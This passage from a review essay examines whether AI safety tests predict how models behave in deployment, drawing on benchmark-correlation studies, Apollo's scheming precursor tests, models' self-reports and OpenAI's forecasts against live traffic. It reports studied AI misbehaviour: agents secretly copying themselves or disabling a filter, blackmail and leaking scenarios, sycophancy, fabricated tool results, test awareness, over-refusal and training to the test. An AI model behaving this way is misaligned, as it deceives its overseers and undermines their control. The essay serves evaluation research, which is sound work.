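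The formula is also valid only if every model is an independent case, which is rarely true because developers release models in families that share training data and methods. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models predicted which new ventures would raise the most money, and the predictions of the GPT-5 variants correlated with one another at .80 to .97. In a panel of 18 models from six families, an *r* of .50 would have an interval from .04 to .78 if the models were independent, but from −.52 to .93 if the models within each family behaved identically, because there would then be only six distinct cases. The correct interval is presumably somewhere between these two. To account for this, Desai and colleagues resample whole families instead of single models when they calculate their intervals.

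The choice of models can matter as much as their number. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Perlitz and colleagues that the measured agreement between benchmarks depends on which models are compared and on whether the comparison covers the whole ranking or only the top. A developer choosing between leading models should care mostly about agreement at the top, where there are even fewer models to compare.

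### Rare outcomes

Suppose people use two models equally often. One gives a bad reply 1 time in 10,000 and the other 2 times in 10,000. Switching from the worse model to the better one would prevent half of the worse model's bad replies. But the correlation between which model wrote a reply and whether the reply was bad is only about .004.

For two equally used models with misbehavior rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an average rate *p̄*, the correlation is

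*r* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (2√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*))).

When both rates are tiny, the top of this fraction shrinks faster than the bottom. In each row below, the second model is twice as risky as the first:

| First model's rate | Second model's rate | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | .004 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | .013 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | .041 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 | .140 |
| 2 in 10 | 4 in 10 | .218 |

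Even if the first model never misbehaved and the second misbehaved in 2 of every 10,000 replies, the correlation would be only .01, a tenth of the value Cohen called small.

Like Abelson's correlation for a single turn at bat, the .004 describes only how well one can predict a single reply. A developer choosing between the models needs the ratio of the two rates and the number of failures they imply. The problem is worst when someone compares tests for different harms. A test for rudeness, which might be fairly common, will tend to have a higher correlation across replies than a test for something much rarer and more serious, even if both identify models that carry twice the risk.

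### Pooling different behaviors

When researchers pool different behaviors in one calculation, a test can correlate strongly with deployment rates just by reproducing the large differences between common and rare behaviors. It can still rank the models wrongly, as in the earlier example of rudeness and invented sources.

The pooled correlation can be high even when a test contains no information about which model is safer. Suppose that the typical rates of different behaviors vary with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. A model's actual and predicted rates each differ from the typical rate for that behavior by about a factor of two, but the two deviations are independent. In base-10 logarithms, the variance between behaviors is 1 and each deviation adds a variance of .09 (the square of log 2), so the pooled correlation is 1/1.09, or .92.

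That is slightly higher than the .91 that Williams and colleagues report across behaviors and releases. The evidence that their method can distinguish between releases therefore has to come from their separate check of whether each rate rose or fell.

Pooling can also make a good test look poor. Suppose a set of prompts provokes rudeness far more easily than deception, but deception is more common in real use. Even if the test ranks every model correctly on each behavior, the correlation pooled across both behaviors could be close to zero or negative.

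Researchers can correct for this by calculating the correlation separately for each behavior, or by subtracting each behavior's average from both the predictions and the outcomes before pooling them. Separate correlations usually have very little data. Williams and colleagues studied four releases, so a correlation for any one behavior could have at most four points. Its 95% confidence interval, with a margin of 1.96/√(4 − 3) on Fisher's z scale, would cover nearly every possible value. Subtracting the averages makes better use of the data, but behaviors that rise and fall together in the same release aren't independent cases.

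### When the test prevents the harm

A good test can also correlate poorly with harm in deployment because developers fix the faults it finds. Suppose a developer tests a new model for 100 possible faults. The test flags 20, of which 16 are real, and misses 4 other real faults. The correlation between flags and real faults is .75, which is very good. The developer then fixes all 16 before release, so users encounter only the 4 faults that the test missed, and the correlation between flags and harms in deployment is −.10.

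When a developer changes a model after testing it, the model stays in the data, but its old score describes a version that nobody uses. Under range restriction, by contrast, a bad model disappears from the data. Retesting after the fix gives a score for the right version but doesn't show how many of the original warnings were correct, which one would want to know when deciding whether to trust the test next time.

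Developers can also use "we prevented it" to excuse false alarms. In the example, the 4 false alarms and the 16 correct warnings look the same in deployment, because neither group leads to harm. A developer who wants credit for the 16 should be able to show that the fault occurred before the fix and stopped afterward. One way is to run a deployment simulation on the unfixed version, which measures how often the fault appears without exposing users to it.

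The fix may also work only on the test. If a developer trains a model to refuse the exact prompts in an evaluation, its score will improve while its behavior with real users stays the same. The correlation will then fall for a different reason: the score no longer measures what it used to.

### The dispute over hiring tests

Several of these distortions make a test look weaker than it is, so researchers may want to correct the observed correlation upward. Personnel psychologists did this for decades, and many of their corrections were probably too large.

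The best-known summary, published by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter in 1998, estimated the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at .51, after correcting for noise in the performance ratings and for range restriction. Other researchers had cited it more than 6,500 times by 2023. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues reexamined such corrections. They accepted the range restriction formula but objected to the numbers researchers had put into it.

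The formula requires the spread of scores among everyone who applied, which most studies don't report. Reviewers therefore calculated the restriction in the few studies that did report it and applied the average to the others. Those few were mostly *predictive* studies, in which researchers test applicants and wait to see how those who get the job perform. About 80% of the studies in these reviews were *concurrent*, meaning researchers tested people who already had the job. Employers had almost never used that test to hire them, so Sackett and colleagues argue that hiring had usually restricted the range of scores very little.

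In one European review, 20 of 120 studies supplied a correction factor, which averaged 1.61. This factor and a correction for noise in the performance measures together raised the average correlation from .29 to .62, although 78% of the studies had tested current employees. Other reviewers guessed the factor from how selective employers were, as if the test had been the only basis for hiring. Sackett and colleagues checked this kind of guess using data on the actual spread of SAT scores among applicants and students at 174 colleges. The colleges' average offer rate of 62% implied a factor of 1.54, but the actual factor was 1.2.

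With smaller corrections or none, the estimated correlations between many hiring methods and job performance fell by .10 to .20. The estimate for cognitive ability tests fell from .51 to .31, and structured interviews ranked highest at .42. Sackett and colleagues admitted that they had used and taught the faulty correction methods.

They recommend leaving the correlation uncorrected, and saying that it may be too low, when there is no sound basis for estimating the restriction. They call this the "principle of conservative estimation."

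Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, think this goes too far. They argue that the original basis for hiring could plausibly correlate as high as .90 with the test under study, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. Under those conditions, even current employees would have a noticeably narrower range of scores than applicants. They also argue that Sackett and colleagues' correction method understates the problem.

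Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favor correction whenever the necessary information is available. They agreed that range restriction can be large in the situations their critics describe, but considered those situations uncommon.

Another critique, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023), points out that range restriction may have occurred even when information about it is missing. It also cites older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies found about the same correlations, which would be unlikely if one kind had much more restriction than the other. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because applicants and employees also differ in other ways, including how hard they try and how much reason they have to fake answers.

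Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) objected in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* that the revised ranking compares corrected figures for some hiring methods with uncorrected figures for others, so part of the difference between two methods may come from the corrections. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) replied in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation* that most of these objections do not concern the principle of conservative estimation.

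Sackett and colleagues seem right that nobody should apply a large correction from a different kind of study without evidence that it fits. Their critics are right that leaving a figure uncorrected also involves an assumption. Bobko and colleagues' objection is serious for anyone who wants to rank tests.

### Correcting a safety test's validity upward

Researchers who correct the validity of an AI safety test can make the same mistake, and they have less data with which to detect it. Suppose they observe a correlation of .20 between a test and misbehavior in deployment. Correcting for assumed reliabilities of .7 and .5 raises it to .34. If they also assume that the developer released only the better half of its candidates, and correct for that, it rises to .51. These assumptions move the test from "medium" to above "very large" on Funder and Ozer's scale with no new data.

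The correction depends heavily on how much more the scores of all candidates are assumed to have varied than those of the released models. If the observed correlation is .30 and the candidates' scores varied 1.1 times as much, the corrected correlation is .33. If they varied twice as much, it is .53. An analyst who doesn't know which assumption is closer should report the observed .30 along with both corrected figures.

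AI developers can measure the spread of scores among all candidates more easily than most employers can, because they can test models that they never release. But they would have to decide which of those models count as candidates. The pool should include only versions that they might really have released, because adding a half-trained model that nobody considered releasing would increase the spread of scores and therefore the correction. Outside researchers usually can't see the scores of unreleased models, so for them it is probably best to follow Sackett and colleagues' advice and leave the correlation uncorrected.

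Correcting a correlation for range restriction doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few models, and can increase it. With 11 models, an *r* of .30 has a 95% interval from −.37 to .76. If the full spread of scores is twice as large, correcting both ends widens the interval to −.62 to .92. Reporting only the corrected *r* of .53 would hide that the data don't establish whether safer scores go with safer behavior.

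Researchers can avoid part of the problem by reporting a slope, which is how much the misbehavior rate changes, on average, for each point on the test. Oh and colleagues note that selection on the test itself distorts the correlation but not the slope. In the earlier example, halving the spread of scores lowered the correlation from .50 to .28, but a model one original standard deviation safer on the test would still be half a standard deviation safer in use. A slope from 11 models is just as uncertain as a correlation from 11 models. If developers selected on something other than the test, noise in the scores can also bias the slope.

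## Laboratory comparisons: do safety tests predict one another?

Most of the evidence about what safety tests predict comes from comparing them with other tests. Anyone who can pay for the computing time can make such a comparison, but few researchers outside the large AI companies can check a test against live traffic.

This evidence bears on deployment only indirectly. If two tests with the same stated purpose rank models in the same order, they are probably measuring something broader than their specific questions. At most one can be a guide to that kind of safety in general if their rankings differ, and which model looks safest may then depend on the test a developer chooses.

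The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set the usual standard in 1959. Tests of the same trait should agree even if their methods differ, and they should agree with each other more than with tests of other traits. The second requirement helps rule out agreement caused by a shared method. For example, two multiple-choice tests might agree because both reward models that are good at multiple choice.

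### Tests that share a name

Desai and colleagues adapted this standard for AI benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, ranked their 53 models on every benchmark, and calculated the rank correlation for each pair of benchmarks. They dropped the four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the median one, and four more whose scores depended mainly on whether models gave their answers in the expected form. The instructions for one of these were to reply with a single word, although the correct answers to 52 of its 1,000 questions were two-step routes such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

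Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation was .29 higher between benchmarks for the same ability than between those for the same kind of safety. Within refusal, bias and "safety detection" (recognizing unsafe text), many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near zero or negative. The gap was .21 among models released before October 2024 and .38 among newer ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

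The pattern was similar for individual answers. Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers on pairs of benchmarks, using either one underlying trait for both benchmarks or a separate trait for each. On a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate traits improved the predictions by .012 for benchmarks of the same ability and by .032 for benchmarks of the same kind of safety. Both gains are small, but the larger gain for safety suggests that the safety benchmarks have less in common than the ability benchmarks do.

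The benchmarks could be sound and still agree only weakly, because "bias" can mean treating job applicants differently, believing a stereotype, or failing to notice a difference that matters. A model could plausibly do well on one of these and badly on another, as Desai and colleagues themselves point out. A developer who runs one benchmark and reports the result as the model's bias could therefore miss the other kinds.

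At least one bias benchmark seems to be mislabeled. BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A typical item mentions that a man and a woman go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of .15 (95% interval .07 to .23). A company that improves its model's reasoning could therefore report progress on bias.

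A test's design also affects which other tests it agrees with. Several bias benchmarks score race and gender separately. The average correlation between a benchmark's gender score and its own race score was .72 higher than that between gender scores from different benchmarks. If the scores measured racial bias and gender bias, the gender scores should have agreed more closely across benchmarks. A model may be prejudiced against several groups in the same kind of task, but then the kind of task matters much more than which group is being scored.

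Desai and colleagues also report that sharing a scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of .275 and .138). When they distinguished only between tests scored by an AI judge and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. This second result is less convincing because all but one of the refusal benchmarks used an AI judge and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so the data can barely separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the subject. Only one test helps to separate them, a multiple-choice refusal test that ranked the models similarly to other multiple-choice tests.

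Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly at answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. The average correlation was −.42, a fairly strong relation among the safety benchmarks. A high refusal score therefore partly reflects a general reluctance to answer. The correlation was weaker among newer models (−.30), so developers may be getting better at training models to tell the two kinds of request apart.

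### Safety scores and general capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues warned in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general measure of capability. Developers could then present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Such a benchmark also has little incremental validity, because anyone could have predicted its ranking from scores already public.

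The newer data show that the overlap exists but varies among benchmarks. In Desai and colleagues' study, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated slightly more with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark (an average difference of .04, ignoring the sign of the correlations). The correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior, so more capable models tended to look less safe on those benchmarks.

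Part of that may come from what these benchmarks count as unsafe. WMDP, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A model with more scientific knowledge will get more of them right and look more dangerous. Refusals count as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, so its score reflects both its knowledge and its refusals.

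Wang and colleagues measured capability by combining scores on two tests of academic knowledge, MMLU and GPQA. More capable models tended to do better at customer-service tasks (ρ = .60) but behave less safely in fictional scenarios that gave them a reason to blackmail someone or leak documents (−.44). Capability had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (.08). When the researchers added newer models and roughly doubled the sample, the correlation with safety in the fictional scenarios weakened to −.16 and the correlation with jailbreak resistance rose to .34, although both changes could be due to chance.

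The choice of scoring rule can also create the overlap. R-Judge can be scored in several ways from the same answers. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, correlated .71 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, correlated only .16. Two researchers who ran R-Judge on the same models could therefore disagree about whether it measures safety or intelligence because they had scored it differently.

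Adjusting safety scores for capability is a reasonable check, but it can remove real differences in safety. A more capable model may protect users better because it recognizes more disguised harmful requests. The adjustment matters more when a developer credits its safety work for the score, or when an easier-to-run capability test would predict the outcome just as well. Wang and colleagues' capability measure covers only academic knowledge, so a relation that remains after the adjustment could still reflect skill with tools.

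### Tests of agents

Agents can do more damage than chatbots, so tests of agents should ideally agree at least roughly on which models are dangerous. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four such tests and measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. They found a *W* of .10 (p = .94), which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about −.20 between pairs of tests. Four unrelated rankings would produce a *W* of about .25 on average, so the tests agreed slightly less than would be expected by chance.

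With only 12 models, that doesn't show the tests conflict. They also cover different dangers, including harmful requests from the user, malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email, and shortcuts that break a rule to meet a target. There is no obvious reason why a model that resists one should resist the others, but a buyer who sees a single "agent safety" score will probably assume that it does so.

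Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a larger panel of 18 models. The apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm vanished in the full panel and could easily have arisen by chance. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least .5 in either direction. Even the near-zero correlation for all 18 is unstable, since leaving out one developer's models could move it to −.22 or to .39.

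Wang and colleagues' best evidence of agreement comes from AgentHarm and a jailbreak test. The jailbreak test used 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published templates. After adjustment for capability, the models' rankings on the two tests correlated at .72, with a 95% interval of .17 to .97 calculated by resampling developers.

The correlation remained with another grader, but OpenAI models graded both tests, so the graders may have shared some errors. Also, two models failed to complete AgentHarm for technical reasons. If both had scored .90 for safety, the lower end of the interval would have dropped to −.22.

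The jailbreak test separated models better with three templates than with one. With one template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't distinguish among those 11, and its correlation with AgentHarm was .50. With three templates, no model refused every request.

The agreement was also narrow. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with the blackmail and leaking scenarios was only .13, and InjecAgent's correlation with the jailbreak test was .21. These results suggest that tests of agents agree when they measure nearly the same behavior, so evaluators who want to know about blackmail should probably test for it directly.

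### Early warnings of scheming

Developers want to be warned before a model becomes capable of something dangerous, so some of their safety policies rely on *precursor* tests, which measure abilities the model would need first. In May 2024, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, built precursor tests for *scheming*, which is when a model secretly pursues a goal that conflicts with those of its developers or users. Seven months later Apollo published tests of scheming itself, so it could check whether results on the precursor tests predicted results on the new ones.

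The precursor tests covered an agent's ability to reason about itself and to keep track of what somebody else knows. In one self-reasoning task, the agent has to write an email containing a particular word, and must notice that a filter is scrambling its output and switch the filter off. In one task about others' knowledge, the agent orders supplies for a user's gender-reveal party and must keep the doctor's result from the user until the party. In the scheming tests, an agent has a goal, discovers that its developers want something else, and may deceive them or copy itself elsewhere to pursue its own goal. All of the tests had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints in the harder ones.

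Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each precursor test and each scheming test for *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025), a research note that it describes as less rigorous than a published paper. The easy precursor tests predicted the easy scheming tests to some extent, but the hard precursor tests had no predictive value or were misleading.

An early warning also needs a threshold, a score below which a developer can presume a model is not yet dangerous. Apollo Research tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty and looked for misses, models that scored below the precursor threshold but above the scheming threshold. Some pairs produced few misses, but often for a trivial reason, such as a scheming threshold so high that hardly any model could exceed it. Apollo considered the overall error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions.

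Apollo's hard tests probably failed because many of them depended on a single unlikely insight. In the email task without hints, a model has to suspect that something is altering its words. Such tampering almost never happens in ordinary work, so even very capable models scored zero. A developer who relied on such a test would have been reassured by the zeros while the models were already scheming on the later tests.

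A second explanation is that scheming in these tests depends partly on a model's inclination to scheme, which a test of ability can't measure, however well it is designed. The precursor scores correlated .82 with a general measure of capability, while the scheming scores correlated only .41 with it, which was not statistically significant. Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous behavior directly wherever possible.

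This is one small set of tests, and other precursors may work better. The outcome they were meant to predict was also artificial. In the easy scheming test that Apollo quotes, the agent receives instructions to achieve its goal at all costs and a suggestion to copy itself to another computer. A precursor that perfectly predicted behavior in this test might still not predict scheming by an agent with ordinary instructions.

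### Asking the model

The easiest safety test would be to ask a model how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models standard psychological questionnaires on self-control and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then gave the models tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and *sycophancy*, which here meant changing an answer to match the user's opinion.

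About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, so the answers had some relation to behavior. Of those significant links, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, and chance would give 50%, so knowledge of human personality was almost no help in predicting the direction.

The models' self-descriptions were also easier to change than their behavior. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness it reported but had little consistent effect on its sycophancy. A developer who adjusts a model's personality and checks the result with a questionnaire could therefore overestimate how much the model's behavior has changed.

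Han and colleagues' test may have been too hard to pass. It used broad traits to predict specific acts, which works poorly in people too, as Mischel complained. The models also answered the questionnaires in one conversation and did the tasks in another. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, asked about the specific behavior instead. For example, it asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. In people, intentions of this kind correlate at about .47 with later behavior.

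One study tested 11 models on four tasks, running each model 54 times with different settings and instructions, and checked whether its behavior on the tasks varied with its answers to questions. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was .40 for risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were .06 to .07.

Including the fourth task, a version of the Implicit Association Test, lowers the average to .25. On that task, runs in which the model stated a stronger intention to avoid bias had *more* stereotyped results. Kocielnik and colleagues had a reason to treat this task separately, because people's stated intentions often don't match their scores on such tests either. But a developer who used the questionnaire to screen for bias would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

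They then moved the questions and the task into separate conversations, which is closer to how a developer would use a questionnaire. The table's last column shows how strongly a model's behavior in one arrangement correlated with its behavior in the other.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Repeatability of the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
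| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have caused the behavior it appeared to predict. Models tended to act in line with their answers when the questionnaire was in the same conversation, but behaved differently when it wasn't. Separating the conversations weakened the correlation much less for honesty. Even so, only two of the 11 models had a clearly positive correlation overall when the conversations were separate, and Qwen 235B's fell from .72 to −.14.

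These questionnaires describe people and may miss other ways that models differ. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questions about things models do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Twenty-five models answered each question 30 times, and their answers formed five consistent traits. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary prompts. Three AI judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

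The average correlation between how models described themselves and how people rated them was .09, with a 95% interval from −.07 to .18. Noisy ratings don't explain the low correlation, because human raters and AI judges agreed reasonably well (.51), and correcting for noise left four of the five traits near zero. The fifth trait, wordiness, had a correlation of .40, but its interval also included zero.

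"Guardedness", or caution about doubtful requests, is the trait closest to safety. People rated it more reliably than any other trait, but their ratings correlated at −.14 with the models' descriptions of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Contreras also found that on responsiveness, a broad measure of being a helpful assistant, the models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings but .18 with people's ratings of the same models. The difference was barely significant in a single test (p = .04), so it may not replicate. If it does, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against AI judges would conclude that it worked, despite its weak correlation with people's ratings.

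Blandfort and Pawar (2026) conclude in *Strangers to Themselves* that models' answers about themselves may describe AI models in general rather than the model answering. They measured how often 12 models misbehaved in different situations across nine evaluations. In one evaluation, they recorded how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of several academic subjects. They then asked the models to predict their own rates.

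When a model was given only a description of the situation, its predictions of its own behavior correlated .04 with its actual behavior. Showing it the exact test questions raised the correlation to .24. Its predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated about as well with its own behavior (.28), and the average measured behavior of the other models correlated most strongly (.53). For harmful behaviors, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

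These studies correlate different things, so their results should not be pooled. Kocielnik and colleagues compared runs of one model, Contreras compared different models, and Blandfort and Pawar compared situations. A developer choosing between two models needs evidence from comparisons between models, where the average correlation is close to zero. Questionnaires may help predict how a model's honesty varies with its instructions, but they don't seem to help identify the safer model.

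One of Blandfort and Pawar's results also raises doubts about ordinary tests. They generated new scenarios from the same descriptions as the original tests and measured how the models behaved in them. The correlation with the models' behavior in the original tests was only .14, and it was no better (.11) when the scenario generator was given the original questions, though it reached .56 for one evaluation, of agents acting against their employer. These figures suggest that two scenarios with the same description can produce quite different behavior from the same model, and people who write safety tests often have little more than a description to work from. The figures don't show that a rewritten test would rank models differently.

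### A case of near-perfect agreement

The best evidence that very different tests can agree comes from OpenAI. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took 10,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection of older public chats, and had 15 models from four companies write a new final reply to each. They then ranked the models by the share of replies that GPT-5.4 Thinking flagged as containing anything misaligned.

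The researchers compared the WildChat ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct, such as deception or undermining human oversight. By contrast, about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% were just a greeting. Yet the two rankings of the 11 models they had in common correlated at .973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. That is about the difference that moving one model two places would make to otherwise identical rankings.

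Such close agreement would be hard to explain as luck, even though there are only 11 models and those from the same company aren't independent. For 11 independent models, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about .90 to .99. There is some doubt about which models Sheahan and Carroll compared, because the published Petri chart didn't label every point and they worked out the missing names from release dates.

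Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between Petri and WildChat, but don't know which is right. The first is that a model has a broad tendency to behave well or badly, which shows in ordinary chats and also governs what it does when the stakes are high. If so, developers could use an easy-to-run test on everyday conversations to predict dangerous behavior that is hard to stage. The second is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, which also turn up in its dramatic scenarios. Petri and WildChat would then agree because both measure general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about deception or sabotage.

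The second explanation fits the other evidence better. Results from tests of specific dangers mostly do not agree, as with AgentHarm and the blackmail scenarios, which would be surprising if one broad tendency determined them all. But averaging many kinds of fault into one score tends to cancel out what is specific to each and leave what they share. Comparing Petri's separate scores for deception or sabotage with WildChat would distinguish between the explanations better than comparing the totals again.

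Release dates may also account for some of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll report that the two sets of scores follow similar trends over time. If newer models are better at nearly everything their developers train them for, almost any two broad tests will rank models released a year apart in the same order. The tests could still rank two models released in the same month differently, and that is the comparison a customer usually has to make.

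AI judges score both tests, and they may share preferences. When Sheahan and Carroll replaced their judge with an older OpenAI model, the ranking of the 15 models barely changed (ρ = .971). The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, but OpenAI's models may still share a bias, which is a particular concern because the comparison includes OpenAI's own models.

### From agreement to deployment

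Agreement between two tests carries over to deployment less well than one might expect. Suppose that test A correlates .50 with safe behavior in use, and that test B correlates .72 with test A across the same models. If *a* is the correlation between the two tests and *b* is test A's correlation with behavior in use, then test B's correlation with behavior in use must lie within

*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

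In this example, test B's correlation with behavior in deployment could be anywhere from −.24 to .96. Test B could therefore predict that behavior almost perfectly, or it could have a weak negative correlation with it. If the two tests instead correlated at .97 with each other, the range would be .27 to .70. Very close agreement between tests is therefore some evidence that both predict behavior in deployment, but only if researchers have first shown that one of them does.

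Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat had modest success when checked against live traffic, but that finding doesn't establish that WildChat meets this condition. They forecast the rates of specific misbehaviors in OpenAI's models, whereas the score that agreed with Petri was the share of replies, across four companies' models, in which a judge found any fault. Because the measures and models differ, one can't simply multiply the two results together.

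Two tests may also share a feature that real use lacks. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the example of a model that is about to be replaced. In a questionnaire, the model is told in a few sentences that it will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. An agent working inside the company would get the same news in an email about an upgrade, among lunch plans, jokes and a fire-safety policy. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself or give it two options to choose from. Ten questionnaires could therefore agree with one another and still all be wrong about what the agent would do.

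Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this with studies in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests when they had tools. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that the size of the gap is unknown. Their argument is strongest against questionnaires and weaker against tests in which an agent uses real tools. Even so, a model that recognizes when it is being tested might behave better in all of those tests than it does in deployment.

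Disagreement between tests is also a poor guide to how well they predict behavior in deployment. InjecAgent and AgentHarm rank models differently, but each might predict its own kind of harm very well. A company whose agent reads email from strangers has good reason to care about InjecAgent's ranking, even if AgentHarm's is different.

Even if two tests rank models identically, the rankings don't show how often the models misbehave. Both tests could put 20 models in the same, correct order, while the safest model misbehaved in 1% of conversations on one test and 10% on the other. Its rate with real users might be one in 100,000. A developer needs this real-world rate to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, rather than which model is safest, and comparing tests with each other cannot provide it.

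## Forecasts checked against live ChatGPT traffic

Before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI forecast how often the model would misbehave, then counted how often it did after release. OpenAI also reconstructed the forecasts it could have made for two earlier models. Williams and colleagues report the results, which are probably the most direct public evidence on whether tests before release predict behavior afterward. Their method usually identified which misbehaviors were about to become much more or less common. But its predicted rates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change.

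### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation puts a new model into conversations that its predecessor has already had. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about a tax form, got an answer, and then asked a follow-up question. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's reply to the follow-up and have GPT-5.4 write one instead. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic. They keep each message and everything before it, and remove everything after it.
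2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real ChatGPT as they can make it.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, fix the instructions for an AI grader, and have it check the replies for each behavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, they run the same grader on its live traffic and compare the two rates.

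The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it could miss a model that gradually steers users toward harm. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but saw no meaningful improvement.

Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll, who also co-wrote the later study, published a precursor in December 2025, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's earlier research as able to predict whether a misbehavior would become much more common, which is a weaker claim than predicting its rate. The later study took its list of misaligned behaviors from the precursor, with small refinements.

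The later study used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 behaviors are kinds of content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. In GPT-5.4's live traffic, the grader's rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 replies, for remarks in the model's reasoning that it was being tested, to 322.3 for fabricated facts. Each forecast requires an earlier release to predict from, so the four releases yielded three sets of 20 forecasts.

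### Two forecasts to beat

Simulating hundreds of thousands of replies is worthwhile only if it gives a better forecast than a method that needs less computation. Williams and colleagues compared it with two such methods.

One came from Challenging Prompts, the OpenAI test made of real prompts on which its models had previously failed. Its scores are not rates. GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed reply to 21% of the harassment prompts, but to only 63.4 of every 100,000 messages in live traffic, which is about 330 times less often. To turn scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each behavior,

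log(live rate) = *α* × log(failure rate on the test) + *β*,

using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three models are very few for estimating two numbers, so this is a fairly weak opponent when it comes to exact rates. It also covers only nine of the 11 content categories.

Challenging Prompts can also become too easy. Every model from GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 passed all of the extremism prompts, so the test could not distinguish among them. A change in score may not reflect a change in behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the hate score fell from .943 to .868 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

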